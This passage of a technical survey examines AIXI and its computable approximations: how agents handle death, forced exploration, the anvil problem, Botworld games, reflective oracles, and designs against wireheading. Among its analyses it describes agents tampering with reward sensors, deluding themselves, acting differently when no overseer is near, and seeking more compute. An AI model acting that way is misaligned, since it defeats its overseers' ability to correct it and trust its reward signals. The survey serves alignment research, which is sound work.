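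The theorems do not cover a mere risk of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Each cycle counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. With the same rewards, it would take the risk if the chance of death were below one in three. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, would take it only if the chance were below about 1%. An agent with positive rewards will therefore accept some risk of death for a larger reward, and how much risk it accepts depends on how far ahead it looks.

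Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself until it became dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard.

### Survivors grow confident

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can only learn while it is alive. Suppose the true environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent in every cycle. AIXI's hypothesis class also contains a safe version of this environment, which gives percepts the same relative probabilities but never kills the agent. The agent is certain to survive each cycle in the safe version but has only a 90% chance of surviving it in the true one. Each cycle it survives therefore multiplies the odds of the true environment against the safe one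 by 0.9, and only its death could shift them back.

If AIXI begins by giving the two versions equal probability and ignores all others, it puts the risk of death in the next cycle at 5%. After surviving 22 cycles, it puts the risk at 0.9%, though the true risk is still 10%. Only about one agent in ten would live that long, but every survivor would make the same underestimate.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death from the actions it actually takes approaches zero, whether or not the environment is safe. The estimate can stay high for actions it avoids. For example, if AIXI never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is harmless. An AIXI with negative rewards would instead try apparently fatal actions and, if it survived them, come to doubt that they were fatal.

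### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability has much to do with death. A program in AIXI's mixture may stop making predictions because it describes a world in which the agent dies, or because it is a poor predictor. They know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide.

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. If 10% is unassigned, the agent knows that something will happen with that probability but not what. Its beliefs then correspond to a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which divides the 10% differently among the possible futures. To choose an action, the agent needs a rule for valuing policies under such a set. They examine a pessimistic rule called the Choquet integral, which in this setting gives each policy its value under the least favourable distribution in the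 set.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future has a reward of 0 in every cycle. This is worth the same as death, so the pessimistic rule gives AIXI's usual values. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst future has a reward of −1 in every cycle. Jumping off the cliff is then worth −10, as in the last row of the table, and the agent keeps working. The suicidal behaviour therefore comes from treating silence as death, not from the semimeasure alone.

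Pessimism can also make an agent bolder. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the rewards are 1 and 2, so even the worst future that the rule allows gives a reward of 1 per cycle. By their definition, always taking the risky action then has a value of 4/3, while playing safe has a value of 1. The agent takes a 50% risk in every cycle because its beliefs don't include any outcome as bad as death. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability. The usual method scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to one, so 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.67 and 0.33. This also removes the reversal, because no probability is missing after the scaling.

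### What AIXItl keeps

AIXItl assigns death the same fixed value as AIXI, since it evaluates its candidate programs with AIXI's value function. This causes no difficulty when rewards are between 0 and 1, because a program can approach the value from below. Wyeth and Hutter note that this property can be used to show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of its proof system.

The property generally fails when rewards can be negative. Environment programs that a candidate has not had time to run could lower its running total of rewards, so the total is no longer a valid underestimate.

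The candidate could instead assume the lowest possible reward wherever it has found no further percept. That rating would be valid, but it would treat the absence of a percept as the worst outcome, much as the Choquet integral does. Death would look attractive to AIXItl only if a candidate could prove that the relevant programs never print another percept.

AIXItl gives a default rating of 0 to candidate programs that run out of time. When all rewards are negative, 0 is higher than any living agent can earn, so AIXItl would follow the programs that failed to answer. A designer would have to change this default before asking whether the agent was suicidal.

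### Nothing is missing in a context tree

The reversal has no counterpart in MC-AIXI-CTW. At a leaf that has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the two possible bits have probabilities of

$$\frac{a+1/2}{a+b+1}+\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}=1$$

A weighted average of such predictions also adds up to one, as Veness and colleagues prove for mixtures in general. The agent therefore expects another percept after every history, and every future it simulates in its search runs to the full horizon.

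Veness and colleagues add a constant to every reward in their experiments because their encoding has no negative numbers, and they say this involves no loss of generality. That is true for MC-AIXI-CTW, but the change could matter a great deal for AIXI. In the cheese maze, an ordinary move has a reward of -1, so an agent with AIXI's treatment of death would prefer dying to wandering without finding the cheese. Adding 10 to every reward would raise the reward for each of those moves to 9, and the same agent would prefer to stay alive.

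MC-AIXI-CTW can take death into account only if someone models it as an ordinary state and chooses its reward. The Pacman game treats being caught by a ghost in a similar way, but the agent only loses 50 points and the game restarts, so it can learn from being caught. If death were permanent, the agent would have no counts for it until it died, when it would be too late to learn. A designer could still build a suicidal agent by giving the death state a higher reward than life and adding that state to the agent's hypotheses. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests this with an MC-AIXI agent.

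The short horizon would also make such an agent careless. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 2. If death is a permanent state worth 0, a planner that looks four cycles ahead, as MC-AIXI-CTW did in Pacman, would accept a risk of death of up to about 16% in every cycle to double its reward.

The finding that surviving agents grow more confident of their safety carries over better to computable approximations, because it does not depend on a semimeasure. Suppose one bit of each percept reports whether the agent has died. At a leaf that has recorded 20 survivals and no deaths, the estimated risk is 0.5/21, or 2.4%. If the true risk is 5%, more than a third of agents will survive those 20 cycles, and all of them will estimate the risk at this leaf to be about half its true value. Restarting the agent after each death would correct the estimate by letting it count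 its deaths.

### Agents that must try everything

An agent that avoids the deaths it foresees can still die from an experiment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that agents with a strong guarantee of long-run performance cannot avoid this danger for ever. Their main theorem has three conditions:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment its expected future reward converges, with probability one, to the best achievable from wherever it is.
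2. The true environment is computable and contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Occasional maximum rewards are allowed.
3. Destruction stays within reach. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and a fixed computable plan of $k$ steps, started from that situation, destroys the agent with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.

Under these conditions, the agent is destroyed with probability one unless the third condition stops holding, meaning that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe an advanced agent in the real world that loses this ability as incapacitated, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. The term does not fit a chess program, which can play normally without being able to destroy itself.

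The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose that it pulls a certain lever ten times and never again, although the lever is always there. A second environment is identical to the true one until the eleventh pull, then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable and fits the agent's whole history. In it, the agent misses a large reward in every cycle, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The no-heaven condition ensures that there is a large reward to miss, because an agent that already received nearly the maximum could ignore the lever and lose little.

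The same reasoning applies to any computable plan, including fatal ones. If each attempt at a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts, about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and zero chance of surviving infinitely many.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are optimal only on average over time, if the dangerous situation makes up a positive fraction of all cycles. This version covers Thompson sampling and BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough. The stronger version covers Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves to be strongly asymptotically optimal when its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to start an exploratory expedition when it expects to learn more from it.

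Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from every mistake. Researchers already knew that agents with stronger guarantees, which compare them with the best they could have done from the start, fall into traps. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as any agent could from there.

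### How AIXI escapes

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. It can decide that an experiment would sacrifice too much reward and never return to it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to this step never coming.

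At the beginning, the agent gives a probability of 1/4 to the second action already paying 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, trying it once is worth 0.5875, while never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent has good reason to explore. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455$$

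This is less than 0.5, so the agent gives up and never finds out whether it was wrong. One of the paper's authors describes wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

Whether AIXI avoids dangerous exploration depends on its prior and its experience, so its safety is not guaranteed. It will still take a gamble that could kill it if it considers the odds good enough. Like AIXI, the dogmatic agent that never leaves its corner avoids dangerous exploration by giving up whatever it might have gained.

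### No program meets the first condition

The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent computes its actions, so it covers the limit-computable version of BayesExp. It cannot cover ordinary programs such as AIXItl, because no program is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. For any deterministic program, some computable environment runs a copy of it and rewards only the actions that the program does not choose. The program earns nothing there, although another agent could earn the maximum. Random choices would not help much, since the environment could compute which of two actions the program was less likely to take and reward only that one.

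A program could still be asymptotically optimal in a smaller class. Cohen and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their proof works if the class also contains the imaginary environments with the generous lever. These take little more computation than the true environment because they add only a counter, a copy of the plan and a final reward. Most classes defined by a high limit on computing time would contain them. The result would therefore also apply to an approximation that kept AIXI's breadth and became asymptotically optimal in such a class.

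Context trees are too limited for this. A tree that sees only the last 96 bits cannot count ten pulls of a lever spread over thousands of cycles. The argument that MC-AIXI-CTW approaches optimal reward assumes that every mistake is reversible, so it does not show that the agent must run fatal experiments, or that it will avoid them where they are possible.

### What random exploration adds

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI weighs what it expects to gain from each experiment against what it expects to lose. MC-AIXI-CTW takes some actions at random, without weighing them, so it can step off a cliff even after learning from restarts that the fall is fatal.

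With the cheese-maze settings, the agent takes about 10,000 random actions on average over an unlimited training run. With probability one it eventually stops taking them, so it doesn't try everything infinitely often. Whether it survives training depends largely on how many wrong moves in a row would destroy it. The figures below assume four possible actions and a fatal sequence that works from any starting point, and they count only moves chosen at random.

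| Length of the fatal sequence | Chance of carrying it out during training |
|---|---|
| 1 move | Practically 100% |
| 5 moves | 86% |
| 7 moves | 8% |
| 10 moves | 0.1% |

If exploration continued at a constant rate, all these figures would rise to 100%. The repaired Self-AIXI and AIQI both explore at a constant rate. Their performance guarantees come from this random exploration, but it would also eventually lead them to carry out any fatal sequence of actions of fixed length that remained available.

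### A gridworld with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested exploring agents in *AIXIjs*, on a 10 × 10 grid where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap. A trap gave a reward of −30 in every later step, and a dispenser gave a reward of 1 75% of the time. The agents planned six steps ahead with 1,200 samples per move. Over 20 runs, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explored until they fell into traps. An agent called Mentee did better by leaving its exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were.

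The experiment shows that approximate versions of these agents are reckless within a run of ordinary length, not just in the infinite limit. It does not test whether AIXI escapes this problem, because the comparison did not include a plain MC-AIXI agent. Such an agent would begin with a 25% belief that any given tile is a trap, so stepping onto an unknown tile would lower its expected reward over its six-step horizon by about 0.25 × 30 × 6 = 45. Even a dispenser on every step would give it at most 6. Unless it could first observe that a neighbouring tile was safe, it would probably have stayed where it started, avoiding every trap but never reaching a dispenser.

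## An agent that cannot represent its own hardware

A gridworld agent that falls into a trap keeps running and collecting penalties. But if AIXI controlled a robot, anything that crushed the robot's computer would also stop the agent. Critics argue that AIXI could not understand this and might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. They call this the anvil problem.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. The comparison follows from AIXI's formula, in which the environment programs never produce the agent's actions. Each later action comes from a $\max$, whatever has happened in the world by then. When AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer, it therefore also works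 out which actions it would choose after the computer is destroyed.

The same mistake could cause subtler damage. Suppose AIXI has learnt in detail how its robot works. It can tell that the wires to the motors matter, since cutting them would stop the arms. But the processor that calculates the commands would seem unimportant, because in AIXI's model the commands come from outside the world. One participant in a forum discussion pointed out that the processor would look like a useless component that draws power and might short-circuit the important ones. AIXI would then have a reason to remove it.

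### Whether incomputability is to blame

AIXI's hypothesis class cannot include a world that contains AIXI, because no program can simulate such a world. A computable agent could avoid this problem, but Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that the real defect is AIXI's "Cartesian" separation of the mind from the physical world. The piece is a dialogue between Bensinger and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI.

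Bensinger gives two reasons why AIXItl has the same defect. First, AIXItl considers only hypotheses within its limits on length and time, and its own computation, which takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, is too large to be one of them. Second, AIXItl's definition fixes how it will choose its future actions, whatever its hypotheses imply about the world.

The first reason does not fit Hutter's definition, which limits AIXItl's candidate policies but not the environments it considers. These environments include worlds that contain a computer running AIXItl. No candidate could simulate that computer in $t$ steps, but a candidate would not need to know what the computer was computing to predict that it does nothing once crushed.

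The second reason is sound and unrelated to computability. AIXItl and MC-AIXI are both designed on the assumption that they will keep choosing their actions, which is also why they ignore changes to their own machinery. MC-AIXI's hypotheses are also too simple to describe any computer, including its own.

An anonymous AIXI researcher who replied to Bensinger thought the assumption did little harm. On this view, a world where an accident changes what the agent's actions do is just another environment, so being dead is no different from seeing a black screen and receiving a fixed, low reward forever. AIXI only needs to expect no reward after the anvil falls, either because its actions stop working or because its percepts stop arriving. It does not need to understand that the anvil would destroy its mind.

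How strongly would it have to expect this? Suppose AIXI averages 0.5 per cycle and gives a probability of $p$ to the anvil ending all reward. If that does not happen, there is a chance $g$ that the anvil doubles the reward to 1, and otherwise nothing changes. Ignoring the cycle it takes to drop the anvil, doing so is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)(1+g) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{g}{1+g}$$

If $g$ is 1%, AIXI leaves the anvil alone as long as $p$ is above about 1%. Its behaviour depends on which of two unlikely outcomes it considers more likely, and therefore on where those beliefs come from.

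### Teaching the agent to be careful

Bensinger thinks AIXI would find its own death very hard to predict. A program that continues the usual pattern of percepts is shorter than one that also includes an unprecedented, permanent change, so it gets more weight. But this argument also counts against programs in which dropping an anvil on its own hardware brings the agent an unprecedented benefit. An agent that gives little weight to either kind of program will expect the anvil to change nothing, so the greater danger is indifference, because it would drop the anvil for any small reward.

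One commenter replied that a sufficiently accurate model of the world would make the agent cautious, because it could infer that certain actions would permanently reduce its ability to earn rewards, even if it had never experienced this. The commenter compared any learner that starts with no knowledge and can take any action, not only AIXI, to a baby playing with a loaded gun.

Another commenter answered that a more accurate model could make things worse. An agent with a crude model treats its computer as a single box that has to stay intact for its commands to reach the motors. With a more detailed model, it can distinguish the parts that transmit the commands from the parts that calculate them, and it concludes that it doesn't need the parts that do the calculating.

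Xia's suggestion is to train AIXI with small punishments whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger has three objections:

- The agent learns what its trainers consider dangerous, and they may not recognise every threat.
- It learns to expect a small, temporary punishment, and might accept one to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff.
- It may notice that punishments come only when a person's hand is near the button, and test the cliff edge when nobody is there.

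A punishment about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn would deal with the second objection but not the others. Xia also proposes a scanner that reports the state of the agent's own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output but would still assume that its future actions do not depend on those transistors.

Hutter has insisted, in conversations with Cole Wyeth, that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people used to believe in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. A commenter on Wyeth's account objected that pain protects people, and that those who cannot feel it injure themselves, for example by walking on damaged feet until they lose them. Wyeth answered that engineers could give a robot sensors that lower its reward when they detect damage. The agent could then learn to avoid damage without first knowing what its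 body is.

### Two games that AIXItl loses

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described two games in which AIXItl does badly because it is part of the world. The first is set in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot's program is stored in the robot's own memory registers. AIXItl controls a robot called Rob, whose cargo is worth $1. Another robot, Omega, has cargo worth $100 and will swap only if it can see in advance that Rob will keep his side of the bargain.

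Simulating AIXItl would take Omega far too long, so it inspects Rob's first eight registers instead. Omega requires them to contain a simple program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next step and do nothing else, but Rob may run anything after that.

A short hard-coded program can win in the five steps available, but AIXItl never can, however many times it plays and however high its limits, because it controls only the register that holds its next command. AIXItl occupies the program register, so Omega never finds the program it is looking for.

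AIXItl can lose this game without having any false beliefs. It may learn that Omega will not trade with it, but it still fails because its code affects the outcome and it cannot choose its code. Soares concludes that AIXItl is not superior to every other agent within its limits once agents are part of their environment. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, which compares candidates' ratings without accounting for anyone reading AIXItl's code.

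In the second game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, and Omega can cooperate or defect.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 for each | 1 for each |
| Rob exploits | 3 for Rob, 0 for Omega | 1 for each |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a heavy computation, which heats his processor. Omega measures the temperature and defects whenever Rob heats up. Rob's best option is to avoid heavy computation and cooperate, which gives him a payoff of 2. AIXItl runs a vast number of candidate programs in every cycle and cannot pause, so it gets a payoff of 1 even if it intends to cooperate. MC-AIXI computes far less, but it can't control how much it computes either, because its designer sets the number of samples per move.

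### Objections to the games

One commenter blamed the component that turns AIXItl's output into movements. Every robot needs such a component, the commenter argued, and a robot whose component could not express "move right" would also fail at many tasks. The commenter suggested that the designer could let AIXItl's output overwrite the program register. Soares replied that the result might no longer be AIXItl after its first step, in which case none of the theorems about AIXItl would apply to it. Another commenter expected such an agent to overwrite itself with something useless long before it learnt how the game worked.

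A third commenter proposed a safer arrangement in which AIXItl would output a short program, and the robot would back up AIXItl, run the program and then restore the backup. The programming language would guarantee that every program finishes and that none can alter the backup. For AIXItl, running each program is an ordinary action, so the agent remains AIXItl throughout.

This arrangement seems to win the first game, since Omega inspects only eight registers and allows any code to run afterwards. It might also win the second, if AIXItl produced a program that waited for the processor to cool and then cooperated. Soares's examples therefore show what AIXItl loses when engineers connect it in the most obvious way, but they don't show that it must lose in every robot. The commenter conceded that AIXItl still would not understand that it could die, and that something in the environment could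 interfere with the backup.

Another participant suggested that Rob could run hot in every round so that his temperature revealed nothing. AIXItl already runs hot in every round. If Rob exploits Omega in a fraction $x$ of rounds, Omega earns $2(1-x)$ on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate as long as $x$ is below one half. This strategy works only against an Omega that tries to get the best payoff, whereas Soares's Omega is committed to defecting against a hot opponent.

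One objection was that people would also do poorly in these games, since they can't rewrite their brains at will or stop them from giving off heat. Soares answered that human limitations are no reason to accept the same limitations in an ideal agent.

### Recalculating past actions

Wyeth eventually found that he and Hutter had disagreed about the anvil because they were using different definitions. AIXI's formula specifies its actions only for histories that it could have produced itself, so it leaves open what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen, such as one that engineers caused by putting electrodes in its computer.

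The usual extension has AIXI accept the history and act optimally from there on. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's poor choices are not evidence about the rules of the game, and AIXI likewise learns nothing from the electrodes about how its hardware works.

Wyeth's alternative is for AIXI to ignore the recorded actions and use its percepts to recalculate what it would have done. If $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with ties broken in some fixed way, the recalculated actions are

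$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

where $e_i$ is the percept in cycle $i$. Any difference between these actions and what AIXI sees its body do is then something for its model of the world to explain.

For example, suppose that AIXI chooses to move left, but a magnet next to its processor makes the robot move right. Under the usual extension, AIXI records that it moved right and saw itself move right, so there is nothing to explain. After Wyeth's change, the record contains a decision to move left followed by a movement to the right. If the agent expects this mismatch 1% of the time with a harmless magnet and every time with a magnet that reverses its commands, one trial multiplies the odds that the magnet reverses its commands by 100.

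Wyeth proves that two situations are equivalent. In the first, the repaired agent acts in some environment, and a fixed corruption process alters its actions before they take effect. In the second, ordinary AIXI's actions reach the environment unaltered, and the environment then alters them in the same way. Both agents work out the same intended action from the same percepts, and the same process then changes it, so every sequence of percepts has the same probability in both situations and the expected reward is the same. Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that the repaired agent deals optimally with any corruption that a program could carry out.

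The argument that applies the theorem to the anvil case is informal. Engineers would first tamper with the agent's hardware in harmless ways while the agent learnt about the outside world. The agent would then give more weight to hypotheses in which physical interference with that hardware changes what its body does. From these it could infer that an anvil might interfere permanently, and it would not want to take that risk. It would therefore protect its computer, while still not believing that its choices depend on it.

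In the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions this kind of redefinition as a possible patch in practice. Wyeth does not claim that the redefinition solves every problem that arises from an agent being part of the world. The agent learns about its own hardware only from what happens when something interferes with that hardware, and perhaps could not learn the same thing just by seeing that computers exist.

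### The repair in a bounded agent

Wyeth's change multiplies the running time of near-optimal AIXI by roughly the number of cycles so far, though it does not make the agent harder to compute in principle. For MC-AIXI-CTW in the cheese maze, at half a second per move, recalculating 2,500 earlier moves would take about 21 minutes. The agent could store the results instead, but whatever corrupts its actions might also corrupt its memory.

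No published work appears to have tried the repair on MC-AIXI. It should help with the planner-replacing tile described earlier, where MC-AIXI-CTW's record showed only that the agent had chosen to stand still. If the agent recalculated its actions, the record would show commands to move that had no effect, which context trees can learn to predict. The planner would need to reuse the same random numbers when it recalculated, or sampling noise would look like tampering. If 5% of its moves came out differently the second time, the agent would find 50 false corruptions in 1,000 cycles.

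A more serious difficulty is that a bounded agent's decisions improve with computing power. An agent that received a faster processor might recalculate its old actions, find better ones and treat the originals as corrupted. Wyeth points out that it might then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and so try to acquire more. If he is right, this would be a side effect of a repair meant to stop the agent from destroying its computer. He has not been able to prove it, because the approximations may not converge in a stable way.

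### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth's repair still keeps the agent's choices outside its model of the world. The most obvious way to bring them inside is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and use Solomonoff's theory to predict all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans in the usual way, using the joint model's predictions of each percept given the history and the latest action.

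They show that this model can fail to learn a very simple environment, one that always returns the agent's last action as its percept. For certain infinite sequences of actions, the model's probability that the next percept will copy the action does not converge to 1. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts so far falls towards zero. AIXI's usual mixture cannot fail this way, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and that hypothesis's weight never falls below its initial value.

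The difference arises because hypotheses in joint AIXI also gain weight by predicting the agent's actions. Suppose hypothesis C gives each action a probability of 0.5 and is certain that the percept will copy it. Hypothesis D gives the actions the agent actually takes a probability of 0.9, but gives the percept only a 0.8 probability of copying them. If the percept always does copy the action, D gives each cycle a probability of 0.72 and C gives it 0.5. After ten cycles, D's weight relative to C has increased about 38 times, even though D is worse at predicting percepts.

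With ordinary computable hypotheses, a third that combined D's predictions of actions with C's predictions of percepts would soon overtake both. But the universal mixture also contains semimeasures that a program can only approximate from below. Wyeth and Hutter note that the conditional probabilities of such a semimeasure may not be possible to approximate this way, so the combined hypothesis may not be in the mixture.

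The failure requires someone to choose the actions adversarially, and no program can generate the sequences that cause it. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions, so it might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

They also show that scaling up the model's probabilities so that they sum to 1 removes the failure in deterministic environments. The probability of the correct next percept then approaches 1, whatever actions the agent takes. They think a similar result is unlikely for environments with randomness, but this is an open problem.

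MC-AIXI-CTW does not have this weakness because its context trees take the agent's actions as given, so no tree can gain weight by predicting them.

### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its hypothesis class does not contain the true process that generates its history. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) traces this problem to the halting problem. A Solomonoff predictor needs a halting oracle, but that oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, and a predictor that uses an oracle is not an ordinary program. A stronger oracle could answer questions about that predictor, but not about predictors that use the stronger oracle itself.

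Their solution is the reflective oracle, the kind of device AIQI also depends on. It can determine whether a program will produce a certain output with more than a given probability, even if the program consults the oracle. This seems to create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies.

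The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

With this oracle, AIXI's hypothesis class can include worlds that contain agents as powerful as AIXI. Fallenstein and colleagues designed the oracle partly for games in which AIXI plays against a copy of itself, which AIXI without the oracle cannot model accurately.

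The oracle also makes the agent easier to approximate. Earlier work had shown that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI therefore has an anytime algorithm. This is a randomized program that can be stopped at any moment to get an action, and it approaches the ideal agent if it keeps running. No such result is known for exact AIXI, partly because of the problem of tied actions. A reflective oracle may give either answer when actions tie, so it does not have to confirm the tie.

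Like other limit-computable agents, reflective AIXI is not guaranteed to make good decisions by a deadline. Different reflective oracles also lead to different agents, and Wyeth knows of no objective reason to prefer one. He and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to the problem, but because the agent has unlimited computation, it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

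### One agent among similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint prediction with reflective oracles. Their agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Unlike joint AIXI, these agents are guaranteed to have the true process among their hypotheses, so their predictions converge to the truth.

Because one universe generates everything, including an agent's own actions, those actions can be evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other copy does, so classical game theory recommends it. An embedded agent instead treats its own choice as evidence about the other copy's choice. If the copies choose alike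 with probability $s$, the expected score is $2s$ for cooperating and $s + 3(1-s)$ for defecting, so the agent cooperates when $s$ is above 0.75.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior favours this kind of reasoning. A universe that contains two similar agents has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. The agent therefore starts out expecting whatever else is in the world to be somewhat like itself.

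Bensinger objected that AIXI, unlike him, could not watch other people die and draw conclusions about itself, because it does not regard itself as one mind among many. An agent with Meulemans and colleagues' prior could in principle do so. If it saw a similar robot stop moving for good after an anvil crushed it, the agent would have evidence about what its own actions would be after an anvil fell on it. This is an inference from their theory. Whether the evidence would keep the agent from dropping an anvil on itself would also depend on whether its planner used those predictions or kept assuming that the agent could choose freely afterwards.

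## Agents designed to be safe: do the guarantees survive?

Wyeth's repair changes AIXI so that it protects its own hardware. Other researchers have changed AIXI to protect people, by altering what the agent values or which actions it may take. Their proofs and arguments describe ideal agents that no program can match exactly, and approximation errors remove more protection from some designs than from others.

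### Utility defined on a model of the world

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker uses the delusion box because its utility depends only on what it observes. Hibbard proposes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model's internal variables, which represent the state of the world. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, which he couldn't see as he wrote. He judged from his mental model of the house that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy.

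The agent's model is the single most probable program $q$, given its history $h$. If the program involves chance, many sequences of internal states $z$ may fit the same history, so the agent takes an average:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In one of his examples, a switch takes a random position every fourth step and stays there in between. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can also overwrite its own view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it can predict three positions in four with certainty and must guess the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent leaves its view alone because the score depends on the switch in the model, so a false view wouldn't raise it.

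Hibbard thinks the same reasoning applies generally, because an agent of this kind needs accurate estimates of the world and must therefore keep observing it. He notes an exception for an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world, which can predict everything without looking and so has no reason to prefer real observations. He supports the proposal with two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* adds that some utility functions may value self-delusion directly. The agent's sensors are part of the world, so a badly chosen function could reward a state in which they are broken.

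### When the model leaves out a variable

A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learnt its model. Hibbard therefore expresses it as a description, such as "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent later matches to something in the model. He accepts that the description may match nothing, and then the agent fails or keeps learning.

He also admits the model will be approximate. No known algorithm finds the most probable program, partly because coincidences in the data can support infinitely many alternatives. In practice the agent would search a limited set of programs or use existing methods for learning small probabilistic models.

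Hibbard does not calculate the effect of a wrong model, but we can calculate it from his example. The agent can learn that the switch and its view of the switch are different by briefly overwriting the view and then seeing the old position return. Suppose a crude search instead settles on a model with one variable for both. The description then matches the view, and the agent can make every prediction look correct by overwriting the view with its own last prediction. This gives it a score of 1 instead of 0.875, so it uses the box, and leaving out one variable has removed all of the protection.

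Averaging over several models would help. If the agent gave the one-variable model probability $p$ and the correct model the rest, overwriting would be worth $p + 0.5(1-p)$, which exceeds 0.875 only when $p$ is above 0.75. An agent that acts on the more probable of the two models would overwrite whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

In its current form, MC-AIXI-CTW cannot use Hibbard's design. Its context tree contains recent bits and counts but no variables for hidden parts of the world, so a description could match only the percepts, which the box controls. The gridworld agents in *AIXIjs* could use the design because each of their hypotheses is a map. A designer could assign utility to standing on the dispenser rather than to receiving reward, so the agent would gain nothing from the blue tile. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

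### Reward as evidence

A goal such as making people happy is hard to describe in terms of a model. In value reinforcement learning, Everitt and Hutter keep the reward signal but treat it as evidence about an unknown true utility function. A person or program called the principal sees the state of the world and sends a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent's sensor may then distort that reward.

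Treating reward as evidence is not enough to stop an agent from tampering with its reward sensor. Suppose a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that gives losing a value of −1, and 1/3 to one that gives losing a value of +1. Both give a neutral position a value of 0. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will take the reward of 1 as proof that losing is good. The agent therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, their agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

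The restriction compares two probabilities. $B(r\mid s)$ is the agent's probability that its sensor will show reward $r$ in state $s$. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability of $r$ according to its beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that the action could lead to. If the chess agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1, $B$ gives that reward a probability of 1 while $C$ gives it 1/3, so the restriction forbids the plan. Losing with an honest sensor is permitted but worth only −1/3, so the agent keeps the neutral position.

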